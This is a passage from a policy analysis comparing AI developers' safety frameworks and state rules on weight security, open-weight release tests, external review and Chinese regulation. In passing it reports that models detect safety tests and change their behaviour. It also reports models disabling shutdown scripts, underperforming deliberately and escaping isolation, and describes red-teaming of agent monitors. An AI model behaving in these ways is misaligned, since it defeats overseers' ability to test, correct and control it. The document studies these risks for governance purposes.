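| Meta (version 2) | High threshold; Critical threshold | Stronger access controls, with an exception at Critical |
| Magic | Evidence of skill in a covered threat | Protection against non-state attackers, later states |
| **G42** | Capability thresholds | Four levels |
| **Naver** | None | None in its framework, according to METR |

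### G42's four levels

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* has its own scale of security tiers. The company's online summary gives examples of measures, and METR's excerpts contain the fuller definitions.

| Level | What security should achieve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special protection | "Potential for open-source release" |
| 2 | Make theft "highly unlikely", including by state-sponsored groups | Access controls, simulated attacks |
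| 3 | Resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | Resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights | "Maximum security measures" |

G42 has security tiers with ambitious stated goals. Its Level 2 already covers state-sponsored thieves, whom Google DeepMind's Level 2+ leaves out. But Levels 3 and 4 are almost identical, and Level 3 is actually broader because it also protects algorithmic secrets. The example measures are modest, since encryption first appears at Level 3, while OpenAI lists it as a general protection for unreleased weights.

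G42's tiers are still firmer than Google DeepMind's recommendations, because falling short of one obliges the company to pause development.

G42 developed its framework with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, so METR's finding that the framework has all nine common elements is less independent than it appears. The collaboration may also explain why the framework closely resembles American ones.

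### What Naver's omission means

METR's finding applies only to Naver's AI Safety Framework, and the company's ordinary information-security rules may well cover its model files.

The omission does show that Naver's framework has no rule requiring stronger security for more dangerous models. Naver would have to define a capability threshold for dangerous models before it could write a security tier that applies to them.

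Cohere also has no capability thresholds, but METR credits it with weight security. The passage METR excerpts describes ordinary corporate controls, such as multifactor authentication and malware protection, along with tighter restrictions on unreleased weights. Naver could probably earn the same credit by copying a page from its own security policy into its framework, so the two companies may differ on this point only in how they drafted their frameworks.

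### When the developer publishes the weights

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai release models for anyone to download, so a rule against theft protects those models only until their release. RAND excludes such models from its analysis because there is no value in guarding copies of something already public.

Securing an open-weight model before release still has some use, because a thief might take a version that the developer has not finished testing or later decides to withhold. But if the developer publishes the model a month later, the theft has mostly brought the danger forward by a month. Criticising an open-weight developer for lacking Level 4 security would be misleading unless the critic also considers how it decides what to publish.

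The equivalent provision is a test that a model must pass before the developer releases its weights. Evaluators would retrain the model as a malicious user might, to see what it can do once it stops refusing requests. The developer would set a capability limit in advance and keep the weights private if the model exceeded it.

The limit for an open release should leave a larger margin for error than the limit for a hosted model. OpenAI treats one-time tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may reveal more of them later. If that happens, a company that hosts the model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but it can do neither after an open release.

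Meta's framework contains most of this provision. Before an open release, Meta considers attackers who can fine-tune the model, and it trains the model in dangerous subjects itself to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. The risk rating depends on how Meta plans to release the model, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but too dangerous to release openly.

Meta's cybersecurity test starts with simple hacking challenges, in which a model tries to break into a system and find hidden text. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, it stays at the "moderate or lower" level. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not proceed with that form of release until the company has run harder tests.

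Suppose a model solves 70% of the challenges in its best category, but 80% after extra training in hacking. Meta could offer it as a hosted service that doesn't let customers retrain it, but could not publish the weights without further testing. If the harder tests confirmed the High rating, Meta would have to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Refusals alone would probably not meet that standard, since anyone with the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

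Meta's biological criteria are less convincing for open releases. In its example, the company would require safe responses to at least 80% of the questions on a bioweapons benchmark, and to at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore answer 60% of the questions unsafely under attack and still pass. These thresholds also measure refusals, so they are of little use for judging an open release unless Meta runs the test after retraining the model. Its general principles suggest that it should, but the example does not include this requirement.

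The other American companies with open-weight models have less specific rules. OpenAI bans deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards, which is broad enough to cover publishing weights, and says its safeguards take the form of release into account. How strict the ban is depends on whether OpenAI counts protections that a user can remove. METR found no condition for halting deployment in NVIDIA's framework, so as of December 2025 the framework contained no test that could stop NVIDIA from publishing a model. Google DeepMind makes an exception for open releases whose benefits outweigh the risks, and sets no score that would rule the exception out.

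G42 comes closer to a rule for open release than some of these companies. It mentions open release only at Level 1, for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. This implies that a model needing Level 2 security should stay private, but G42 does not say so explicitly or describe a test that involves retraining.

The Shanghai framework similarly implies that only green-zone models would qualify for unrestricted release. A yellow-zone model needs controls on who can use it, and a developer can't impose those on a model that anyone can download. This rule would work only if a developer tested its models before release, not afterwards as with Qwen2.5 72B.

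No Chinese developer has published a framework that could contain a test for deciding whether to withhold model weights, and China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments do not specify any test result that would keep weights private. Companies may still have internal tests, and Z.ai did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

In an internal memo, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, and he rejects the assumption that capable models are safer behind barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). He wants frontier AI to remain widely available rather than controlled by a few.

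Open release lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, which Meta also counts among its benefits. It can help defenders too. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, to a select group of American organisations. Defenders elsewhere could not use it to find flaws in their own systems, but they could have used an open-weight model of similar ability.

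The main objection to openness is that attackers get the same access and can remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for protecting weights. Openness is also less useful for repairing a model than for repairing ordinary software. If a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and most users will want the update, but someone who wants a dangerous model can keep the old version.

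The strength of Tang's argument depends on the threat, because openness could plausibly improve security against hacking while making biological attacks more likely. Google DeepMind recommends only Level 2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because automated defences could help society adapt after a theft. Wide access might speed up that adaptation. But the company considers some biological and chemical threats much harder to defend against. Giving a model to every laboratory would spread instructions for making a pathogen faster than it would produce vaccines.

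The Chinese government may not share Tang's view. According to Popa, Reuters reported shortly before Tang made these comments in July 2026 that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Shen (2026), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, describes a conflict between the security risks of open weights and an innovation strategy that has depended on open weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just become the first language model from China to rank among the top three globally on leading benchmarks, which increased both the risks and the commercial benefits.

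Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy whom Shen quotes, expects that China may decide some models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form", as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Mythos. Such a rule would depend on what a model can do, much like Meta's test. A limit on overseas access would instead depend on where users are, and would leave anyone in China free to remove a model's safeguards.

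It would also be difficult to enforce while the weights could be downloaded, because a single user in China could copy them abroad. An effective limit would probably require developers to keep their best models on their own servers. Alibaba and Z.ai would then have weights worth stealing and would need security tiers, which open release has so far made largely irrelevant to them.

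## Outside review of models and of compliance

If China restricted open releases, its models would also become harder for outsiders to test, because testers of a closed model have only the access that the company sells or grants them.

Testing is only part of what companies mean by external review, though. The phrase covers three activities:

- model testing, in which outsiders run their own tests on a model;
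- evidence review, in which outsiders read a company's test results and reasoning and judge whether they support its conclusions;
- compliance audits, in which outsiders check whether a company did what its framework requires.

Suppose a framework requires a company to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. A model tester would run a separate biology test. An evidence reviewer would assess whether the company's own test was hard enough to show that the model is safe. An auditor would check that the company ran its test before release, so a company could pass its audit with a test that was far too easy.

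### What the American developers promise

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises about evidence review and audits. About once a year it "will commission a third-party review" of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The audit excludes "substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging whether its argument was sound.

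Separate reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning in the Risk Report, state where they disagree, and comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Their copy has only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise write what they like, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

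Anthropic guarantees such a review only when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's plan for models at that threshold includes external review without the redaction condition, so the two passages do not quite match. For other reports, Anthropic "will work toward" external review and calls the practice an experiment. Version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review, which may be private, and requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

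Anthropic's rules on reviewers' independence are unusually specific. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, and the formal reviewers receive it at about the same time as the board. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to change a decision if the reviewers disagree with it.

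OpenAI's promises are conditional and mainly cover model testing. According to METR's excerpts from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". This "will" is closer to a "may", because OpenAI decides whether the testing is warranted. It makes a similar promise about stress tests of its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives.

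OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, made the company's preparedness team responsible for coordinating third-party audits. METR's excerpts from version 2 include no provision for an outside audit of compliance. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI investigates those reports itself.

The other American companies give outsiders smaller roles. Google DeepMind assesses its own adherence to its framework, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the assessment. It also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but this doesn't let them check for themselves. Microsoft relies on "independent internal audit", which normally means auditors who work for the company but don't answer to the team they are auditing.

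| Developer | Role for outsiders | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Audit procedural compliance | "will commission", about once a year |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Review the evidence in Risk Reports | "will" in defined cases; otherwise "will work toward" |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Test models and safeguards | "will", if OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Advise on the evidence | "may opt" |
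| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Receive information about serious risks | "aim to"; "may also consider" |
| Meta (until April 2026) | Join the risk assessment | "where appropriate" |
| Magic | Help with tests; advise on changes to thresholds | "potentially"; "with input from" |
| xAI | Receive warnings of imminent threats | "may notify" |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | None quoted | Internal oversight |
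| **G42** | Review the framework itself | "will be conducted", annually |
| **Naver** | None quoted | Internal oversight |

Except for Anthropic's, these entries come from the passages METR chose to illustrate accountability and updates. "None quoted" means that those passages don't provide for outside testing, though the company's framework may do so elsewhere.

California now requires large developers to describe in their frameworks their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could apparently answer that none were. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would go further and require annual independent compliance audits of larger developers, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

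### What outsiders have done

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of evidence review. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 employees, mainly about whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

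METR concluded that this survey was too weak to support Anthropic's case. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which covers both a negligible chance and one just under 50%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic wanted to use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level.

Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially chose a higher probability. METR thought the follow-up might push people towards lower answers, although it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

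METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, while AI could speed up progress dramatically even if people still chose the overall direction. METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Model testing alone would have supported Anthropic's conclusion without revealing the weak survey. An audit of whether Anthropic followed its procedures would probably have missed it too, since Anthropic had written and published the report it promised.

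METR's independence in this review had limits. Anthropic saw drafts and, because the process was a pilot, could veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants Anthropic to be able only to redact future reviews, not veto them, which is closer to what Anthropic's current policy describes.

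Outsiders have had varying access to OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks from 21 July 2026. They had access to OpenAI's codebase and about a dozen of its staff. METR's separate investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved was originally planned as two days on the premises. According to METR's explanation, quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, OpenAI invited METR back twice because the data METR first received had limitations. OpenAI was helpful in extending the visit, but it also decided how much METR could see.

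Some outside review doesn't depend on a promise in one company's framework. METR based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on models and information that participating companies had shared, along with tests of public models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published tests of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

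None of these reviewers could stop a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that a private company is still "grading its own homework" and that all the frontier labs make the final decision on releases. The Future of Life Institute found that the updated American frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", though it credited Anthropic for its commitments. The exercises above all tested models, safeguards or arguments, and none was a compliance audit, the only review that Anthropic promises on a regular schedule.

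### Presence or independence

G42 promises an annual external review without OpenAI's conditions. But the reviewers assess the framework, checking that it is adequate and comparing G42's practices with industry standards. They could judge the framework excellent even if G42 was ignoring it, unless they took the comparison as a reason to examine what the company actually does.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is responsible for compliance. Its four members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They review the company's most capable models, investigate possible violations and report serious ones to the executive committee. This internal arrangement is clear and more explicit than xAI's, but it relies on G42's own managers to check the company.

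The passage on external review also leaves out who the reviewers will be, how G42 will ensure their independence, and whether it will publish the results. These details matter because METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Either would be well qualified to review the framework, but would partly be reviewing its own advice.

Naver's Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, an internal working group decides which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The passages METR quotes from Naver mention no role for outsiders at any stage. Those it quotes from Amazon and NVIDIA also describe only internal oversight, by senior leaders at Amazon and by separate risk teams at NVIDIA.

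The non-Western frameworks include accountability as METR defines it, since the definition also covers purely internal oversight. They fall short on independence, as do most of the American frameworks. G42 gives outsiders a more regular role than most American companies do, while Naver is much like Amazon in this respect. Anthropic is the exception among the American companies, with both a regular outside audit and rules about who may review its evidence.

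The main outside review under the Shanghai framework has been Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing of models developed by other organizations. Its findings were similar to those of Western labs, according to the newsletter Import AI. But the models were already available to use, and the laboratory had no role in deciding whether to release them.

### What outsiders can check in China

Chinese developers publish very little evidence for outsiders to review. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm based in California, checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

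China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SemiAnalysis found safety test results for 31 of 857 models. Only nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

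The count covers only published results, and the companies may have tested many of the other models privately, especially for the security assessment that China requires before a public release. It also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model from 2026, so the share for the models that matter most could be considerably higher or lower than 3.6%. The figure also doesn't show how American companies would do on the same test. The figure of nine is still striking, because a result published after launch can't help anyone outside the company question the decision to release.

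Concordia AI counted developers instead of models and found that three of thirteen had published risk results. This share is higher than 3.6%, partly because a developer counts even if it published results for only some of its models.

Chinese companies face outside testing at home. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, runs safety tests and recruits companies through the China AI Industry Alliance. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low and nine as medium.

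Unlike Naver's internal bodies, these tests are independent of the developers, but outsiders learn little from them about any particular company because CAICT anonymises most of its results. If CAICT reports that a model resisted attacks badly, a customer choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek won't know which model it was, though its developer may.

The range of risks CAICT covers has also varied. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) found that CAICT updated its benchmark every quarter, more regularly than the other Chinese safety benchmarks the newsletter checked. The first edition, in April 2024, included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", which is close to what American frameworks call loss of control. Later updates were narrower. The one for the last quarter of 2024 tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which also handle images or other media, against various attack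 methods.

A second state project began in July 2026, when an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its designers plan to cover 31 specific risks with automated stress tests and human oversight.

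None of the six headings is about biological weapons, offensive hacking or loss of control, although some of the 31 risks might be. This fits the finding in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese regulators remain focused mainly on information security and content. The companies' part in building the benchmark also raises a question about independence. Developers know where models fail, so their help should improve the tests, but they have an interest in tests that their own models can pass. It would help if the institute published named results and kept some questions secret from the companies.

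### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Some of the most informative published results about Chinese models come from foreign governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after its release. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks as an agent. Unlike CAICT's anonymous scores, these findings are about a named model, so Z.ai's customers can act on them.

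CAISI's full report combines its own tests with results that Z.ai reported about itself. Some readers might distrust CAISI because it is an agency of a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, but GLM-5.2's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run similar tests. Irregular, a private evaluator, has already done so. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes running the model on machines outside Z.ai's control, on tasks that ranged from short technical exercises to finding vulnerabilities in real targets.

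Outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model more easily than a closed American one. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence about Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's permission to enter its offices, while Irregular only had to download Z.ai's model. But the weights contain no record of what Z.ai tested before release, what its staff concluded or who approved the decision, so reviewers would still need that evidence from the company. Auditors also can't check Z.ai's compliance with a safety framework until it publishes one.

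CAISI's test also came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.2's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the release of the weights as still to come, so Moonshot could in principle have used the result to decide whether to go ahead, though it had made no public promise to do so.

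Z.ai used a similar interval for GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to allow for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Months earlier, the company had told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. Z.ai is a Chinese developer with no framework, yet it involved outsiders before an irreversible release, which OpenAI's wording does not strictly require OpenAI to do.

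Another weakness of testing any model from outside is that it may recognise the test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, used a version of an Anthropic test to put Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that several of the models could detect the evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on awareness of being tested. With open weights, researchers can at least examine a model's internals for signs that it has recognised a test. To find out how it behaves in ordinary use, they would also want the developer's usage logs, which are not released with the weights.

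## Whether state rules do the work of the missing provisions

A company may omit a provision from its framework because state rules already require the same thing, an explanation called regulatory substitution. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek may not need its own halting condition, because a regulator can block the release of its model.

If regulatory substitution explains the missing provisions, each one should correspond to a binding rule with the same effect. The rule has to cover the same models at the same stage and address the same danger. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not replace a rule for internal deployment, because it would take effect too late, nor would a test for illegal content replace a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The rule should also predate the omission it is supposed to explain, or the company should at least have expected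 the rule when it left the provision out.

### What China checks before a public release

The best candidate for a state rule that does the work of the missing provisions is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, providers must register a model and pass a security assessment before release if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider of generative AI to the public to pass the assessment. The narrower final version still gives someone outside the company the power to stop a release, which none of the outside reviewers of American models has had.

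However, the Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Measures would therefore not apply if Alibaba's engineers let an unreleased Qwen model write and run the company's code, however capable the model was. They also do not cover a service that a Chinese company sells only abroad.

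The rules are less clear about open-weight models. The national standard that supports the assessment defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Publishing weights offers neither kind of interface, though the "etc." could cover it. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open source among the main features of China's approach. A company that publishes a model's weights and also runs a public chatbot on it would need approval for the chatbot, but not necessarily for publishing the weights.

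The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it was written to support registration and testing, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it.

A provider first has to document where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how it will monitor the service. It then tests the model for 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

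- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine, namely inaccurate and unreliable answers.

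None of the standard's 31 categories mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could fit some dangerous questions under terrorism, national security or harm to someone's health, but the way the standard scores a model would make it a poor test for catastrophic misuse.

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discriminatory risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The model passes if at least 90% of a sample of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism, and the provider tests the model on the whole bank. A model that answered every terrorism question harmfully and every other question safely would score 97.5% and pass on this measure.

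The Chinese test's 90% pass mark may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, where harm grows roughly with the number of bad replies, but it makes little sense for weapons, where one good set of instructions could be enough. The test also examines only a model's answers to questions, without the elicitation that a test of dangerous capabilities needs. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore do well on it by giving inoffensive answers.

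The provider also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. This content test is carefully designed, but it has a different purpose from the tests in a safety framework.

In a February 2024 draft of the requirements, Chinese regulators told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and specifically mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues point out that the final standard's list of 31 risks includes none of these. They conclude that China's current measures are aimed mainly at content and security harms, not at preventing catastrophes.

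The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, 01.AI and MiniMax helped draft the standard, but none of them has published a safety framework. This gives some support to the view that state rules substitute for company frameworks. These companies have put work into the state's safety rules and may well regard those as the proper place for safety provisions, even though the standard covers other risks.

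### Guidance on catastrophic risks

The Chinese documents that discuss weapons and loss of control are mostly guidance. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a government text about AI risks in general rather than a developer's safety framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new version every September since 2024.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The third version came out on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

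TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is quite specific about misalignment. The risks it lists include models gaining system privileges without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and refusing users' instructions. It describes reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test results, which closely resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The framework lists weight theft as well, as a possible result of flaws in computing infrastructure.

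Amazon's and NVIDIA's frameworks have nothing comparable on deception, but the document does not bind companies. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, who describes it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, though it isn't mandatory. Ignoring it might therefore cause a company trouble with regulators later, but would not break the law.

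TC260, a government committee, calls for active study of consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This suggests that there are no binding rules on the subject yet.

China's emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, finalized in September 2025, are also guidance. They sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models, and backdoors. A provider should prepare for an emergency, watch for one, contain it, and then review its response. This would help a company that discovered a dangerous model in use, but the guidelines do not specify which test result should have stopped the company from deploying it.

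China's rules for AI agents come closer to replacing the missing provisions. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines in May 2026 that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, and under them users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. But an instruction to improve is hard to enforce without a level that companies have to reach.

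The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an October 2025 update added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the new language is general and does not amount to any of the five provisions.

The industry commitments of December 2024 and July 2025 are even weaker evidence that state rules replace the missing provisions, because they are promises by companies. In the December 2024 text, companies promised testing that includes "alignment checks", and state backing might put real pressure on them to carry it out. But if a company's promise counted as a state rule, the Seoul commitments would count too, and nobody argues that those relieve Z.ai of the need for a framework.

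### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI statute, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on these measures. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations in training, which probably no Korean model had reached when the Act took effect. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

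The Act could eventually serve some of the functions of a safety framework, but it does not explain Naver's omissions well. METR had already read Naver's framework in December 2025, before the Act was in force. The Act also does not specify when a company must halt or which attackers its weight security must stop, and Naver is vague or silent on the same points. Even if Naver was relying on the Act, its models might be too small to trigger the relevant duties.

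The UAE appears to have no comparable statute. It has relied on national strategies and voluntary principles, including its 2024 AI charter. G42's detailed framework fits the idea that state rules take the place of company commitments in one respect, since G42 had few legal duties and wrote its own. But the help it had from METR and SaferAI seems to explain the framework's detail more directly.

### The five provisions against Chinese rules

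China is therefore the real test, because it has the most rules and the most developers without a framework.

| Provision | Nearest Chinese rule | Status | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting conditions | Security assessment before public release | Binding | In part: it can stop a public service, mainly over content |
| Internal deployment | Guidelines on AI agents | Guidance | No: the Interim Measures exempt internal use |
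| Misalignment | Governance Framework 3.0; guidelines on AI agents | Guidance | No: it describes the danger without obliging a company to act |
| Weight security | Separate environments for training and for running models | Recommended standard | No: one level for every model |
| External review | Security assessment; optional third-party assessment | Binding; optional | In part: it is independent, but mainly about content |

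Of the missing provisions, halting conditions are the ones that state rules match most closely. A company that fails the assessment can't lawfully offer the service, whatever its competitors are doing, and it can't rewrite the rule as Anthropic rewrote its own. The state can also intervene without setting a threshold in advance. In March 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete important emails or production data.

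That was a quick response to a system already in wide use. It did not stop anyone from developing such a system, and the assessment doesn't either. China has no binding equivalent of G42's promise to pause development when its security falls short, or of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

For weight security, providers should, under the national standard, keep the environments where they train and run a model separate, physically or logically, to prevent data leaks and improper access. They should also audit their code regularly and check models for backdoors. These precautions are sensible and may make theft harder, but they are the same for a simple customer-service bot as for a model that could automate cyberattacks, so they don't form tiers. Chinese companies have an official counterpart to this provision only if it is read as generously as METR read it when crediting Cohere with weight security.

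External review is the provision that China's system appears to cover best, but none of the forms it takes obliges a company to let an outsider check whether its model can help make a weapon, or to publish what the outsider finds. The regulator does not work for the developer, and it sees documents that the public never sees. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models. There is also official testing, such as that done by the state-affiliated CAICT. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates.

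State rules therefore explain part of two gaps and almost none of the other three. Even for those two, the rules rely on an assessment that mostly covers a different kind of harm. A Chinese developer could comply with every binding rule in the table and still have no plan for a model that deceives its evaluators.

### How much of the American text reflects law

The same question applies to American companies, which now also write their frameworks under legal duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to a million dollars.

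New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text is nearly the same, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

In Europe, the AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers safety frameworks, protection against theft and incident reporting. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

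| Provision | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Halting conditions | Describe thresholds and safeguards; no fixed duty to halt | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| Internal deployment | Describe how the company manages risks from internal use | Assess risks during the model's whole life |
| Misalignment | Cover models that evade their developer's control | Treat loss of control as one of four main risks |
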